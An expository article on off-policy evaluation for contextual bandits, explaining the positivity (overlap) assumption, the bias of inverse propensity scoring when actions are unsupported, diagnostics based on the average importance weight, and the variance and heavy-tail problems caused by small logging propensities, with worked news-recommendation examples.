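# The positivity (overlap) assumption in off-policy evaluation and learning, and the cost of clipping small propensities

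## Estimating a new policy's value from logged decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using data collected under a different rule. For example, a news site may have millions of records of which article it showed to each visitor and whether the visitor clicked. Its engineers can use these records to estimate how many clicks a new selection rule would have earned, instead of testing the rule on live visitors. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, point out that live tests take a lot of engineering, can make the site worse for the people in the test, and are hard to repeat because online metrics vary so much over time. In medicine, a live test may also be unethical.

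The usual method weights each record to correct for the difference between the old policy and the new one. The estimate is right on average only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take, a condition called positivity, or overlap. Very small chances also cause problems, because the few records of an action that the old policy almost never took get very large weights. Practitioners often limit ("clip") those weights, which introduces a systematic error.

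### One context, one action, one reward

The standard model for such records is the contextual bandit. The system observes a context x, which is whatever information it has before it decides, such as a visitor's age and location, a search query, or a patient's chart. It then chooses one action a from a finite set and receives a reward r for that action, say 1 for a click and 0 for no click. It does not observe what the other actions would have earned. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, every training example comes with the right answer, so an engineer can score any new classifier on the old examples.

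A policy assigns a probability to each action a in each context x. The logging policy, π0(a|x), was used to choose the actions in the data, and the target policy, π(a|x), is the one to be evaluated. The propensity of a logged decision is the probability π0(a|x) of the action taken. A complete log contains the context, action, reward and propensity for each decision.

Write q(x,a) for the expected reward of action a in context x. The value of a policy is its expected reward per decision,

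V(π) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) q(x,a) ],

where E_x averages over the contexts that arrive. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, define it in the same way, and the definition has changed little in the past fifteen years.

Suppose a page has one slot, which can show article A, B or C, and the system cannot tell visitors apart, so there is only one context. The logging policy shows A to 90% of visitors, B to 9% and C to 1%. The target policy would show A to 20%, B to 30% and C to 50%. The true click rates, which the engineers do not know, are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 respectively. The target policy's value is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.28.

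Averaging the clicks in the log gives the value of the logging policy, about 0.112, which is very different because nine out of ten records are about the weakest article. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch in the proportions of actions between the two policies the key challenge of the field.

One could also fit a model that predicts the reward of every action and evaluate the target policy on the predictions. But the model learns mostly about the actions that are common in the log. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) gives the example of a log with a million records of one action and a hundred of another. A learning algorithm that has to trade accuracy on one against accuracy on the other will overwhelmingly favour the common action, even though the target policy may choose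 the rare one.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs no model of the reward. It multiplies each logged reward by an importance weight, the ratio of the target probability to the logging probability, and takes the average:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i w_i r_i, with w_i = π(a_i|x_i) / π0(a_i|x_i).

If the target policy would take an action ten times as often as the logging policy did, each record of that action gets a weight of 10. In the example, the weights are 0.22, 3.33 and 50.

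| Action | Logging probability | Target probability | Importance weight | Click rate | Contribution to the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The last column is the product of logging probability, weight and click rate, and it adds up to 0.28. A log of 1,000 visits in exactly the expected proportions would have 90 clicks on A, 18 on B and 4 on C. After weighting, these become 20, 60 and 200, which total 280, or 0.28 per visit. The four clicks on C supply five sevenths of the estimate, and one more or one fewer would change it by 0.05.

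An estimator is unbiased if its average over many hypothetical logs of the same size equals the true value. The proof that IPS is unbiased starts from the fact that all n records come from the same process, so the expectation of the average equals the expectation of a single term, w times r.

1. E[w r] = E_x [ Σ π0(a|x) · (π(a|x) / π0(a|x)) · q(x,a) ], where the sum runs over the actions with π0(a|x) above zero. This line only writes out the average over what a log can contain. An action with zero propensity never enters the log and so has no term in the sum.
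2. = E_x [ Σ π(a|x) q(x,a) ], over the same actions. **Here π0 cancels.** The probability that an action enters the log and the denominator of its weight are the same number.
3. = E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) q(x,a) ], now over all actions. **Here the proof uses positivity.** If π0(a|x) is above zero wherever π(a|x) is above zero, then every action missing from the sum in line 2 has π(a|x) = 0, and putting it back adds nothing.
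4. = V(π), by definition.

Without positivity, line 2 still holds, but the sum leaves out part of the target policy's value. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, prove the result one action at a time. They first show that the reward divided by the propensity, counted only when the logged action is a, has expectation q(x,a), then weight the actions by π. Their proof needs a nonzero propensity at the same step, where the denominator cancels.

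Line 1 treats an action's mean reward in the log as the mean reward it would have under the target policy, which requires two further conditions. The first, called unconfoundedness in causal inference, is that no hidden cause influenced both the choice of action and the reward. The second, called consistency, is that the reward depends only on the action taken in that context, and not on what the system did elsewhere. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that a logging policy that randomises with known probabilities guarantees the first condition by construction, while the second can fail in feeds with several slots or on social platforms.

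The proof makes no assumption about the shape of q, and it doesn't require knowing the distribution of contexts, because the old and new policies face the same one. This simplifies the calculation in a large system. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes an ad-placement engine in which a page view passes through user, query, eligible ads, bids, scores, layout, prices and clicks. If engineers replace only the scoring model, every other factor in the weight cancels, leaving the probability of the recorded scores under the new model divided by their probability under the old one.

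Li and colleagues checked the approach against live traffic on the Yahoo! front page. For ten days in November 2009, the site showed randomly chosen articles to one group of visitors, which produced about 40 million events with roughly 20 articles available at any moment. The researchers kept the events in which the policy under test would have picked the article the visitor saw, and computed the click rate on those events. With uniform logging over K articles, this is IPS with weight K on each kept record and zero on the rest, except that it divides by the number of records kept rather than the expected number. The site served the policy live to a second group of visitors, and the estimates came very close to that group's click rates, both for single articles and for the policy as a whole on each day.

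To get this agreement, the researchers had to count consecutive views of one article as a single visit, because visitors who see the same article repeatedly click less. In later comparisons between learning algorithms, they could check only the ratios of offline to live click rates, because unrecorded business rules had affected the live results. The agreement is still good evidence that the estimation method works with real users. It is weaker evidence about ordinary production logs, because every article here had about a one in twenty chance of appearing, so positivity held by design.

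### From survey samples to click logs

In *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, Zhao (2026) traces the idea behind IPS to Hansen and Hurwitz's 1943 work on surveys that reach some kinds of people or firms less often than others. If a type of unit is less likely to enter the sample, each sampled unit of that type should count for more. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, Horvitz and Thompson (1952) turned this into a general technique for samples with unequal selection probabilities. To estimate a population mean, the statistician divides each sampled unit's value by its selection probability, adds up the results and divides the sum by the population size. The IPS formula does the same, with the logged action in place of the sampled unit.

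The word "propensity" comes from Rosenbaum and Rubin's *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (1983). They considered patients who receive one of two treatments. Each patient has two possible responses, but the doctor sees only one, so estimating a treatment's effect is a missing-data problem, as it is with the articles a visitor never saw. Rosenbaum and Rubin defined the propensity score as the probability of receiving a particular treatment given the patient's observed characteristics, and used it mainly to match and group comparable patients. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Rosenbaum brought Horvitz–Thompson weighting to observational studies in 1987.

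Around 2010, researchers at internet companies applied the method to logs of advertising and news recommendation. In these settings the system itself makes the choices and can, in principle, record their probabilities, but often it had not done so. Strehl and colleagues worked with advertising logs whose logging policy was unknown and possibly not random, and they estimated the propensities from how often each ad appeared in each kind of context. They justified this by arguing that a system that always shows ad a on Monday and ad b on Tuesday can be treated as one that tosses a coin between them, provided that the two days have equally many events, drawn from the same distribution. Natsubori and colleagues now list personalised medicine and education among the applications, alongside advertising and content recommendation.

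### How much the log has to cover

The proof uses the weak form of positivity, which requires only that π0(a|x) be above zero wherever π(a|x) is above zero for the one target policy being evaluated. Papers call this condition common support, full support or coverage, but these names don't reliably indicate what a paper assumes. In the example, a target policy that divided visitors between A and B would satisfy the weak form even if the site had never shown C.

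The strong form of positivity requires π0(a|x) to be above zero for every action in every context. Rosenbaum and Rubin assumed it when they required each patient's probability of treatment to lie strictly between zero and one. They needed this because the average treatment effect compares both treatments across the whole population. Survey statisticians likewise need every unit to have a positive chance of selection, because every unit counts towards a population mean. Zhao's version lets the selection probabilities shrink as the population grows, but none of them may be zero.

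The weak form is enough for evaluation, which involves one given policy. Off-policy learning instead searches a class of candidate policies for one whose value is close to the best in the class. The simplest procedure estimates every candidate's value from the same log and picks the candidate with the highest estimate. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) stress in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that, for those estimates to be unbiased, the logging policy has to cover every action that any candidate might take, including the bad candidates.

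With a handful of hand-written rules this may still be a modest demand. With a neural network it is not. Such a network usually gives each action a score f(x,a) and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

π(a|x) = exp(f(x,a)) / Σ_b exp(f(x,b)),

where b runs over all actions. An exponential is never zero, so every softmax policy gives every action some probability, and for such a policy the weak form already amounts to the strong form. One could reply that this is a technicality: if a finished policy gives an action one chance in a billion, it hardly matters whether the log covers it. For a single finished policy that seems right. But training moves the scores about, and a flexible enough network can put nearly all of its probability on any action in any context. The search therefore needs sound estimates for policies that lean heavily on actions which the final policy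 may hardly use.

Few working systems can give every action a positive probability in every context. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a film or music service with a large catalogue, where only a small percentage of titles may have any chance of appearing under the logging policy, and where showing the rest would mean showing many people things they do not want. Strehl and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, which compares the learned policy only with the best candidate whose chosen actions all had a propensity above some threshold. They accept that the method will overlook an excellent policy with little support in the log. If a system always takes the action it currently rates best, its log fails even the weak form of positivity, which covers only the actions the target policy might take, for any target policy that would ever choose differently.

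## When the logging policy never takes an action

Suppose the news site's logging policy had shown article A to 90% of visitors, B to 10%, and C to none. The target policy would still show C to half of all visitors, so positivity fails. C is then an unsupported action, meaning one with zero probability under the logging policy in a given context.

### Two worlds with the same log

Imagine two worlds that differ only in how visitors respond to C. In one, nobody ever clicks on it, and the target policy's value is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.08. In the other, everybody clicks on it, and the value is 0.58. The probability of any particular log is a product over its records,

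Π_i p(x_i) · π0(a_i|x_i) · p(r_i|x_i,a_i),

and the click rate of C could enter this product only through a record that shows C. No log contains such a record, so every possible log is equally likely in both worlds.

An estimator is a calculation on the log, so its average result is also the same in both worlds. Because 0.08 and 0.58 are 0.5 apart, that average must be wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one world. A larger log or a better formula cannot remove this error, so statisticians call the value unidentified. Only an assumption about C from outside the log can narrow the range of possible values.

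Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, call evaluation "hopeless" when the logging policy always takes one action and the target policy always takes another. They also prove that an action can be common in the log but never appear in the contexts where the target policy takes it. Their example has two equally frequent contexts and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1. The logging policy takes action 0 in context 0 and action 1 in context 1, so each action makes up half of the log. The target policy does the reverse. The rewards in two possible worlds are as follows:

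| Context | Action 0, first world | Action 1, first world | Action 0, second world | Action 1, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both worlds, the logged reward is 0 in context 0 and 1 in context 1. The target policy's value is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. Overall action counts therefore cannot establish positivity, which must hold in each context.

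Determinism alone does not cause this failure. If the site had alternated between the two actions as visitors arrived, it would have taken both actions in both contexts. Langford and colleagues prove that such a log allows accurate evaluation, even without randomness, if the choice of action does not depend on the current context and each action occurs often enough. The result also covers a company that has rotated through several ad-placement policies. If the choice of policy never depended on the page or the visitor, the log can be used to evaluate any new policy that always picks an ad one of the old policies would have picked.

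How much remains unknown depends on how often the target policy takes unsupported actions. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the policy's value into a part earned from supported actions, which the log identifies, and a part earned from unsupported ones, which it does not. If rewards must lie between ℓ and u, the unidentified part lies between ℓ and u times the average probability that the target policy places on unsupported actions. Sachdeva and colleagues call that average the support divergence,

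D(π|π0) = E_x [ Σ_{a: π0(a|x)=0} π(a|x) ].

In the example it is 0.5. Since a click rate lies between 0 and 1, the target policy's value is between 0.08 and 0.58. Bounds of this kind go back to the economist Charles Manski in 1990, and nobody can tighten them without further assumptions. The available remedies are to add an assumption about the missing rewards, accept a range, or change the target policy. *DOLCE* (2025) surveys several of them. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) instead try the missing actions on live users.

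### IPS counts a missing action as zero

IPS returns a single number even when the logged data can only narrow the target policy's value to a range. It does this without a warning because the log has no records of C, so IPS never computes the weight for C, which would be 0.50 divided by zero.

Without positivity, the proof that IPS is unbiased stops at line 2, where the sum covers only the supported actions. Subtracting the true value, which sums the same terms over all actions, leaves

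E[V̂(π)] − V(π) = − E_x [ Σ_{a: π0(a|x)=0} π(a|x) q(x,a) ].

Proposition 1 of Sachdeva and colleagues shows that the bias of IPS is minus the target policy's expected reward from unsupported actions. In the example, the bias is −0.50 × 0.40 = −0.20, so IPS converges to 0.08 instead of the true value, 0.28.

The bias stays at −0.20 however much data the site collects, because the formula does not include the size of the log. The estimate also looks very precise. With 10,000 visits, its standard error is about 0.004, compared with 0.032 when the logging policy showed C to 1% of visitors, because the log has no records with a weight of 50. An analyst who compared only standard errors would prefer the log that leaves out the best article. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that clipping and other ways of reducing variance cannot help here, because the problem is bias.

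The IPS limit of 0.08 equals what the target policy would earn if nobody clicked on C, because IPS in effect gives every unsupported action a reward of zero. Whether that is pessimistic depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose the engineers subtract 1 from every reward, so that a click counts as 0 and no click as −1. The visitors and the policies are the same, but the IPS limit becomes 0.20 × (−0.90) + 0.30 × (−0.80) = −0.42.

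| Coding of rewards | True value | IPS converges to | Error | Click rate IPS assumes for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click 1, no click 0 | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Click 0, no click −1 | −0.72 | −0.42 | +0.30 | 1 |

On the original scale, −0.42 corresponds to 0.58. The two codings carry the same information but put the estimate at opposite ends of the range consistent with the log. This matters in practice because machine-learning software often minimises a loss, and minimising a loss between 0 and 1 is the same as maximising a reward between −1 and 0. A missing action then receives a loss of zero, the best possible score.

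### What this does to learning

When a learning procedure uses IPS to compare many policies, each policy's estimate has its own error, and the procedure may pick the policy whose value is most overestimated. With rewards between −1 and 0, the policy "always show C" gets an estimate of exactly 0, the highest possible, whatever visitors think of C. C is the best article in this example, but Sachdeva and colleagues note that designers of a logging policy tend to exclude actions they expect to do badly, in which case the procedure favours the worst actions available. In their experiments, shifting the rewards from [0,1] to [−1,0] made the policies learned with plain IPS much worse.

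Their Theorem 1 describes the worst case. Take any class of policies that includes the logging policy. Then some assignment of rewards between r_min and r_max exists under which IPS, even with infinite data, can select a policy that falls short of the best one by at least

(r_max − r_min) × max_π D(π|π0).

The proof constructs such an assignment. It is simplest when rewards cannot be negative.

1. Give every supported action the reward r_min and every unsupported action the reward r_max.
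2. A policy with support divergence D is then worth r_min + (r_max − r_min) × D. The best policy is the one with the largest support divergence.
3. The IPS estimate of that same policy converges to r_min × (1 − D), because the unsupported actions drop out. If r_min is above zero, this is highest at D = 0. If r_min is zero, all policies tie. Either way the procedure can return the logging policy, which has D = 0 and is worth only r_min.
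4. The shortfall is (r_max − r_min) times the largest support divergence in the class.

Step 3 fails if r_min is negative, because r_min × (1 − D) then rises with D and the procedure finds the best policy. If all rewards are at or below zero, the proof needs the reverse assignment, with r_max for supported actions and r_min for unsupported ones. The procedure can then return the policy with the largest support divergence, which is now the worst, and the shortfall is the same. The published proof gives only the first assignment, although the illustration that follows it uses rewards between −1 and 0. If the reward range includes both negative and positive values, neither assignment produces the full shortfall.

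In the illustration, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad policy is worth −0.7. Sachdeva and colleagues state that IPS may return the bad policy if its support divergence is 0.6 or more. Suppose the bad policy places 60% of its probability on unsupported actions, each with a reward of −1. Those actions contribute −0.6 to its value but never appear in the log. The other 40% of its probability contributes the remaining −0.1, so IPS estimates the bad policy at −0.1. If the good policy has full support, its estimate is also −0.1. If unsupported actions accounted for slightly more of the bad policy's losses, IPS would rank it above the good policy. This mistake is impossible when the divergence is below 0.6, because leaving out the unsupported actions cannot raise the bad policy's estimate to −0.1, and on this reward scale IPS never puts the good policy below its true value in the limit.

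If the same rewards are put on a scale from 0 to 1, the policies are worth 0.9 and 0.3. A gap in support can then only lower an estimate, so the bad policy's estimate never exceeds 0.3. But the good policy's estimate can fall to 0.3 if the policy places 60% of its probability on unsupported actions with a reward of 1. Gaps in support can therefore lead to rejecting a good policy when rewards are positive, whereas with negative rewards they can lead to choosing a bad policy whose actions are mostly missing from the log.

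The theorem bounds the worst case, and real rewards will rarely be that unfavorable. With non-negative rewards, a system may end up with a cautious policy that stays close to its previous one, which many operators could accept. Still, a single policy with a large support divergence is enough to make the guarantee weak. If every context has some unsupported action, a flexible softmax class contains policies with a support divergence close to 1, and the theorem allows a loss of almost the entire reward range.

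### Checking the average weight

A simple calculation can reveal missing support. Sachdeva and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 2, that the expected importance weight and the support divergence add up to 1:

1. E[w] = E_x [ Σ_{a: π0(a|x)>0} π0(a|x) · π(a|x)/π0(a|x) ], since only supported actions enter the log.
2. = E_x [ Σ_{a: π0(a|x)>0} π(a|x) ], because π0 cancels.
3. = 1 − D(π|π0), because the target policy's probabilities add up to 1 in every context and D is the share on unsupported actions.

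In the example, a record of A has weight 0.22 and a record of B has weight 3. Their expected average is 0.90 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.5, so the support divergence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The check uses only the logged propensities and the target policy's probabilities for the logged actions, so it doesn't require the rewards or a list of the unsupported actions.

The average weight also explains the effect of recoding. Adding a constant to every reward changes the IPS estimate by that constant times the average weight. The average weight here is 0.5, so subtracting 1 from each reward lowered the estimate by only 0.5, from 0.08 to −0.42, although the policy's true value fell by 1.

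*Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) turns this into a statistical test of a log's quality. The test computes the average weight for artificial target policies and raises an alarm if it differs from 1 by more than chance would explain. One of these policies picks every action with equal probability. Its expected average weight equals the average fraction of actions that the logging policy supports, which is two thirds in the news example. Each of the others always picks the same action, and the average weight for "always pick C" is 0. Both versions of the test check the strong form of positivity, so they can raise an alarm over an action the real target policy would never take.

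London and Joachims ran the tests on simulated logs of 100,000 records with ten actions. They removed the least common action from a fraction of the records and counted how often the tests missed the gap. The tests almost never missed it when the action was absent from more than about 10% of the records, but they were less reliable when the fraction was smaller.

In smaller logs, chance can hide much larger gaps. Suppose the site uses the original logging policy, which showed C to 1% of visitors, and the target policy moves a tenth of all visitors from A to a fourth article that the site has never shown. The expected average weight is then 0.9. A log of 1,000 visits contains ten records of C on average, and each adds 50/1,000 = 0.05 to the average weight. Two extra records of C are enough to bring that average back to 1, and about three logs in ten contain at least two extra.

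Sachdeva and colleagues give a bound on this kind of error. If p_min is the smallest positive propensity, the average weight over n records is within ε of its expectation with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−2 n ε² p_min²). For p_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the bound requires about 7.4 million records to guarantee a probability of 95%. This is very cautious, since a normal approximation suggests that about 38,000 records would be enough with the original news policies. In a real system, p_min is usually unknown, because a log that stores only the propensities of chosen actions contains no information about actions that were never chosen.

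An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the logging policy never takes an action when the action is only missing from the sample. Under the original logging policy, about 37% of logs with 100 visits contain no record of C, and their average weight is about 0.5, just as if C were unsupported. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes between an action that cannot occur and one that did not occur in the sample. In its example, all 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics took the action under study. They could come from a population where such people have no alternative, or from one where 1% of them do otherwise, since 86% of samples of 15 from the second population would look the same. More data would eventually include an exception if the sample came from the second population, but until one appears, an analyst can only use background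 knowledge to tell which population it is. Engineers have an advantage over epidemiologists here because they can have the system record the probability of every action at each decision.

London and Joachims warn that a flexible target policy can learn to give each logged action roughly its logged probability. Every weight is then close to 1, and so is their average, even if the data are flawed. The test policies should therefore be fixed before anyone looks at the log.

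### Where the zeros come from

A logging policy may exclude an action deliberately. Khan and colleagues point out that trying every action at random can be unethical or too expensive when the stakes are high. For example, doctors avoid giving penicillin to patients with a known allergy. Zivich and colleagues note that the true probability of giving it is slightly above zero, because mistakes happen, but they still treat this as a structural gap. An action may also have zero propensity because it didn't exist when the data were logged, as with an article published this morning and records from last month, no matter how much the old policy randomised.

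Business rules produce zero probabilities that don't appear in the log. London and Joachims describe a recommender in which a model picks a song and separate rules then filter the picks, for instance to keep explicit songs away from children or to avoid playing the same artist several times in a row. If the system logs the model's probabilities, a blocked song has a positive logged propensity but a true probability of zero, and the remaining songs appear more often than their logged propensities indicate. Suppose the rules block a song in a fraction ε of contexts. The expected average weight for "always pick this song" is then at most 1 − ε, while for songs that are never blocked it is above 1.

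A sound log must have an average weight of 1 in the equal-probability test, but a log with wrong propensities can pass too. In an example from London and Joachims, three actions have logged propensities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 but true probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The ratios of true to logged probability are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 1. Testing each action separately would expose the error, because two of the three averages would be far from 1.

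Positivity fails most completely in deterministic systems, which always take the action with the highest score. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) write in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that large industrial systems often work this way, because choosing randomly among many actions would be inefficient and risky. They illustrate the consequences with a single context and three items. A site can show the items in six orders, but the logging policy always shows the same one.

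| Ranking | Logging probability | Target probability | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a1, a3, a2 | 0 | 0.3 | undefined |
| a2, a1, a3 | 0 | 0.3 | undefined |
| a2, a3, a1 | 0 | 0.1 | undefined |
| a3, a1, a2 | 0 | 0.0 | undefined |
| a3, a2, a1 | 0 | 0.2 | undefined |

Tanaka and colleagues count five rankings that violate positivity. Only four violate the weak form, because the target policy never shows a3, a1, a2 either. The support divergence is 0.9. Every record has weight 0.1, so the average weight is 0.1 in a log of any size, and in this case a single record is enough to detect the missing support. IPS divides the average reward of the one logged ranking by ten. Even if all six rankings were equally good, IPS would estimate the new policy's average reward as a tenth of the old policy's.

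One common approach is to weight each position in the list separately, which assumes that a user's response to an item does not depend on the items around it. The target policy puts a1 first with probability 0.4, a2 second with probability 0.3 and a3 third with probability 0.4, and these probabilities are also the weights. The other six combinations of item and position never occur in the log, but the target policy uses all of them. The method covers more of the target policy than whole-ranking IPS does, but it still misses 60% of the target policy's probability at the first and third positions and 70% at the second.

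Tanaka and colleagues also ran simulations in which policies ranked six items, which can appear in 720 orders. They used each estimator to compare a deterministic logging policy with a new policy that was better on average. In 100 trials at each log size, whole-ranking IPS, the position-by-position version and a third standard method never rated the new policy higher, so collecting more data did not help. Every weight is 1 for the logging policy, so its estimate is its average reward, while the estimate for any other policy omits whatever that policy would earn from rankings the site never showed. When those rewards are positive, the omission biases the comparison toward the logging policy. Tanaka and colleagues get around this by using the randomness of users' clicks in place of the missing randomness in the rankings, which requires assumptions about how people click.

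## When the logging probability is small but not zero

If the news site shows C to 1% of its visitors, positivity holds and IPS is unbiased. This means the estimate is correct on average over many hypothetical logs, but an analyst has only one. The estimate from a single log can be far from 0.28 because about one record in a hundred has a weight of 50.

### The variance of IPS

IPS averages n independent terms, each equal to w times r, so its variance is the variance of one term divided by n. For clicks, the variance of one term works out as follows:

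1. Var(w r) = E[w² r²] − V(π)², because positivity makes E[w r] equal to V(π).
2. E[w² r²] = E_x [ Σ_a π0(a|x) · (π(a|x)/π0(a|x))² · q(x,a) ]. This step uses r² = r, which holds because r is 0 or 1.
3. = E_x [ Σ_a (π(a|x)²/π0(a|x)) · q(x,a) ]. **Squaring the weight puts π0 in the denominator twice, and only one of the two cancels.**

The variance of the estimate is therefore

Var(V̂) = (1/n) · ( E_x [ Σ_a (π(a|x)²/π0(a|x)) q(x,a) ] − V(π)² ).

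*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives the general formula, in which the mean squared reward replaces q. The problem is the ratio π²/π0, which grows without limit as the logging probability of an action the target policy takes approaches zero.

| Action | Share of the log | π²/π0 | Click rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.044 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
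| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.01 | 25 | 0.40 | 10.000 |

The products add up to 10.20, and subtracting 0.28² leaves a variance of 10.13 per record. C accounts for 98% of the sum, although it appears in only 1% of the records. If the site ran the target policy, π²/π0 would reduce to π and the variance per record would be 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.20. Estimating from the log therefore takes about 50 times as many records for the same precision. A standard error of 0.01 requires about 2,000 visits under the target policy, compared with about 101,000 from the log.

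If the site had shown C to only 0.1% of visitors, the variance per record would be about 100. It would fall back to about 0.2 only if the propensity were exactly zero, and the error would then be bias instead.

IPS is a form of importance sampling, which statisticians developed largely for computer simulation. In a simulation, they can choose a sampling distribution that keeps the weights bounded. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) points out that someone with a finished log can't do this, because the data come only from the logging policy.

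Small propensities also inflate the variance of the doubly robust estimator, which adds an importance-weighted correction to a reward model's predictions. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) shows that, for a policy that picks one action per context, the estimator's variance in each context is at least one constant divided by that action's propensity and at most another constant divided by the same propensity.

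### Usually too low, occasionally far too high

The variance measures the typical size of the errors but not their distribution, which is very uneven here. The estimate centres near 0.08 in the 37% of 100-visit logs where C never appears, and also in the 30% where C appears but nobody clicks on it. Each click on C adds 50/100 = 0.5 to the estimate.

| Clicks on C in 100 visits | Share of logs | Average estimate |
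|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.58 |
| 2 or more | 6% | 1.08 or higher |

No row gives an estimate close to the true value of 0.28. About two logs in three give an estimate that is much too low, and about one in sixteen gives an estimated click rate above 100%. The estimator is unbiased only because the rare large overestimates balance the common underestimates.

The estimated standard error is too small in the same logs. Analysts compute it from the spread of the weighted rewards, the largest of which is 3.33 when the log has no click on C. The standard error is then about 0.045, while the true standard deviation of the estimate is 0.32. The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −0.01 to 0.17. Over all logs of 100 visits, such intervals contain the true value only about 38% of the time, compared with about 90% for logs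 of 1,000 visits. Bootstrapping the log does not help when C is missing, because every resample also lacks C.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse this failure in the simulation of rare events. A sampler may draw many relevant cases with moderate weights before it reaches the region where the weights are huge. Until then, the estimate is far too low, but the sample variance looks stable. They prove that, with too few samples, the estimator in effect measures the probability of a smaller event contained in the event of interest. The news estimate of 0.08 is a simple example because it includes only the part of the target policy's value that comes from A and B.

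These errors also distort the choice between policies. Suppose the engineers use a log of 100 visits to compare the target policy, worth 0.28, with a policy that always shows B, worth 0.20. Whenever the log has no click on C and at least one click on B, the estimate for "always B" is almost certain to be higher. About 56% of logs meet this condition, so the engineers would pick the worse policy more often than the better one. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) identified this problem in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* and called it unfairness. Each estimate is right on average, but the engineers choose by comparing estimates from a single log.

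In *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Metelli, Russo and Restelli prove an anticoncentration bound for plain IPS, which is a lower limit on the probability of a large error, when the policies differ too much. The bound leaves little room for a better analysis to show that plain IPS is more accurate than its variance suggests in such cases.

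### When the variance is infinite

In the news example the smallest propensity is 0.01, so the variance is finite and the normal approximation becomes accurate once the log is large enough. With many contexts there may be no smallest propensity. Suppose a hospital wants to know how patients would do if all of them received a treatment that some kinds of patient have almost never received. Each treated patient has weight 1/π0(x), and the variance depends on how often π0(x) comes close to zero.

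*Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (Ma and Wang, 2018) describes this with a tail index γ, which is greater than 1. The fraction of patients with a propensity below a small number p is roughly proportional to p^(γ−1), so a smaller γ means more patients with tiny propensities. The probability that a record has a weight above M then falls like M^(−γ). The variance depends on the squared weights, so it is infinite when γ is below 2.

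The threshold γ = 2 corresponds to propensities spread roughly evenly near zero. At or above it, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples. Below it, the error shrinks like n^(−(1−1/γ)) instead of n^(−1/2). With γ = 1.5, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four times as much.

The estimate's limiting distribution is also no longer normal. It is a Lévy stable distribution, which is generally skewed, and when rewards are never negative, its long tail is entirely on the high side. Confidence intervals based on a normal distribution therefore remain wrong however much data there is, and Ma and Wang note that the standard bootstrap fails as well. They instead build intervals by recomputing the estimate on many smaller subsets of the data, scaled by each subset's standard error.

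Whether the estimator's variance is finite can depend on ordinary modelling choices. If a logistic function turns a score into the probability of treatment, the variance can be infinite when the frequency of very low scores falls only exponentially. If the scores are normally distributed, very low scores are rarer and the variance is finite. The sample variance can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it is finite in every log. Enforcing a minimum logging probability guarantees a finite variance, but with a minimum of one in a million, the variance could still be too large for any available log to give a useful estimate.

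### Effective sample size and the weights nobody drew

Analysts often summarise the spread of the weights by the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i².

n_eff equals n when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) treats an n_eff far below n as a sign that only a few records determine the estimate. Under positivity, the average weight tends to 1 as the log grows, so n_eff/n tends to 1/E[w²]. In the example, E[w²] is the sum of the π²/π0 column, 26.04, so the ratio is about 3.8%, and a log of 10,000 visits has an effective size of about 384.

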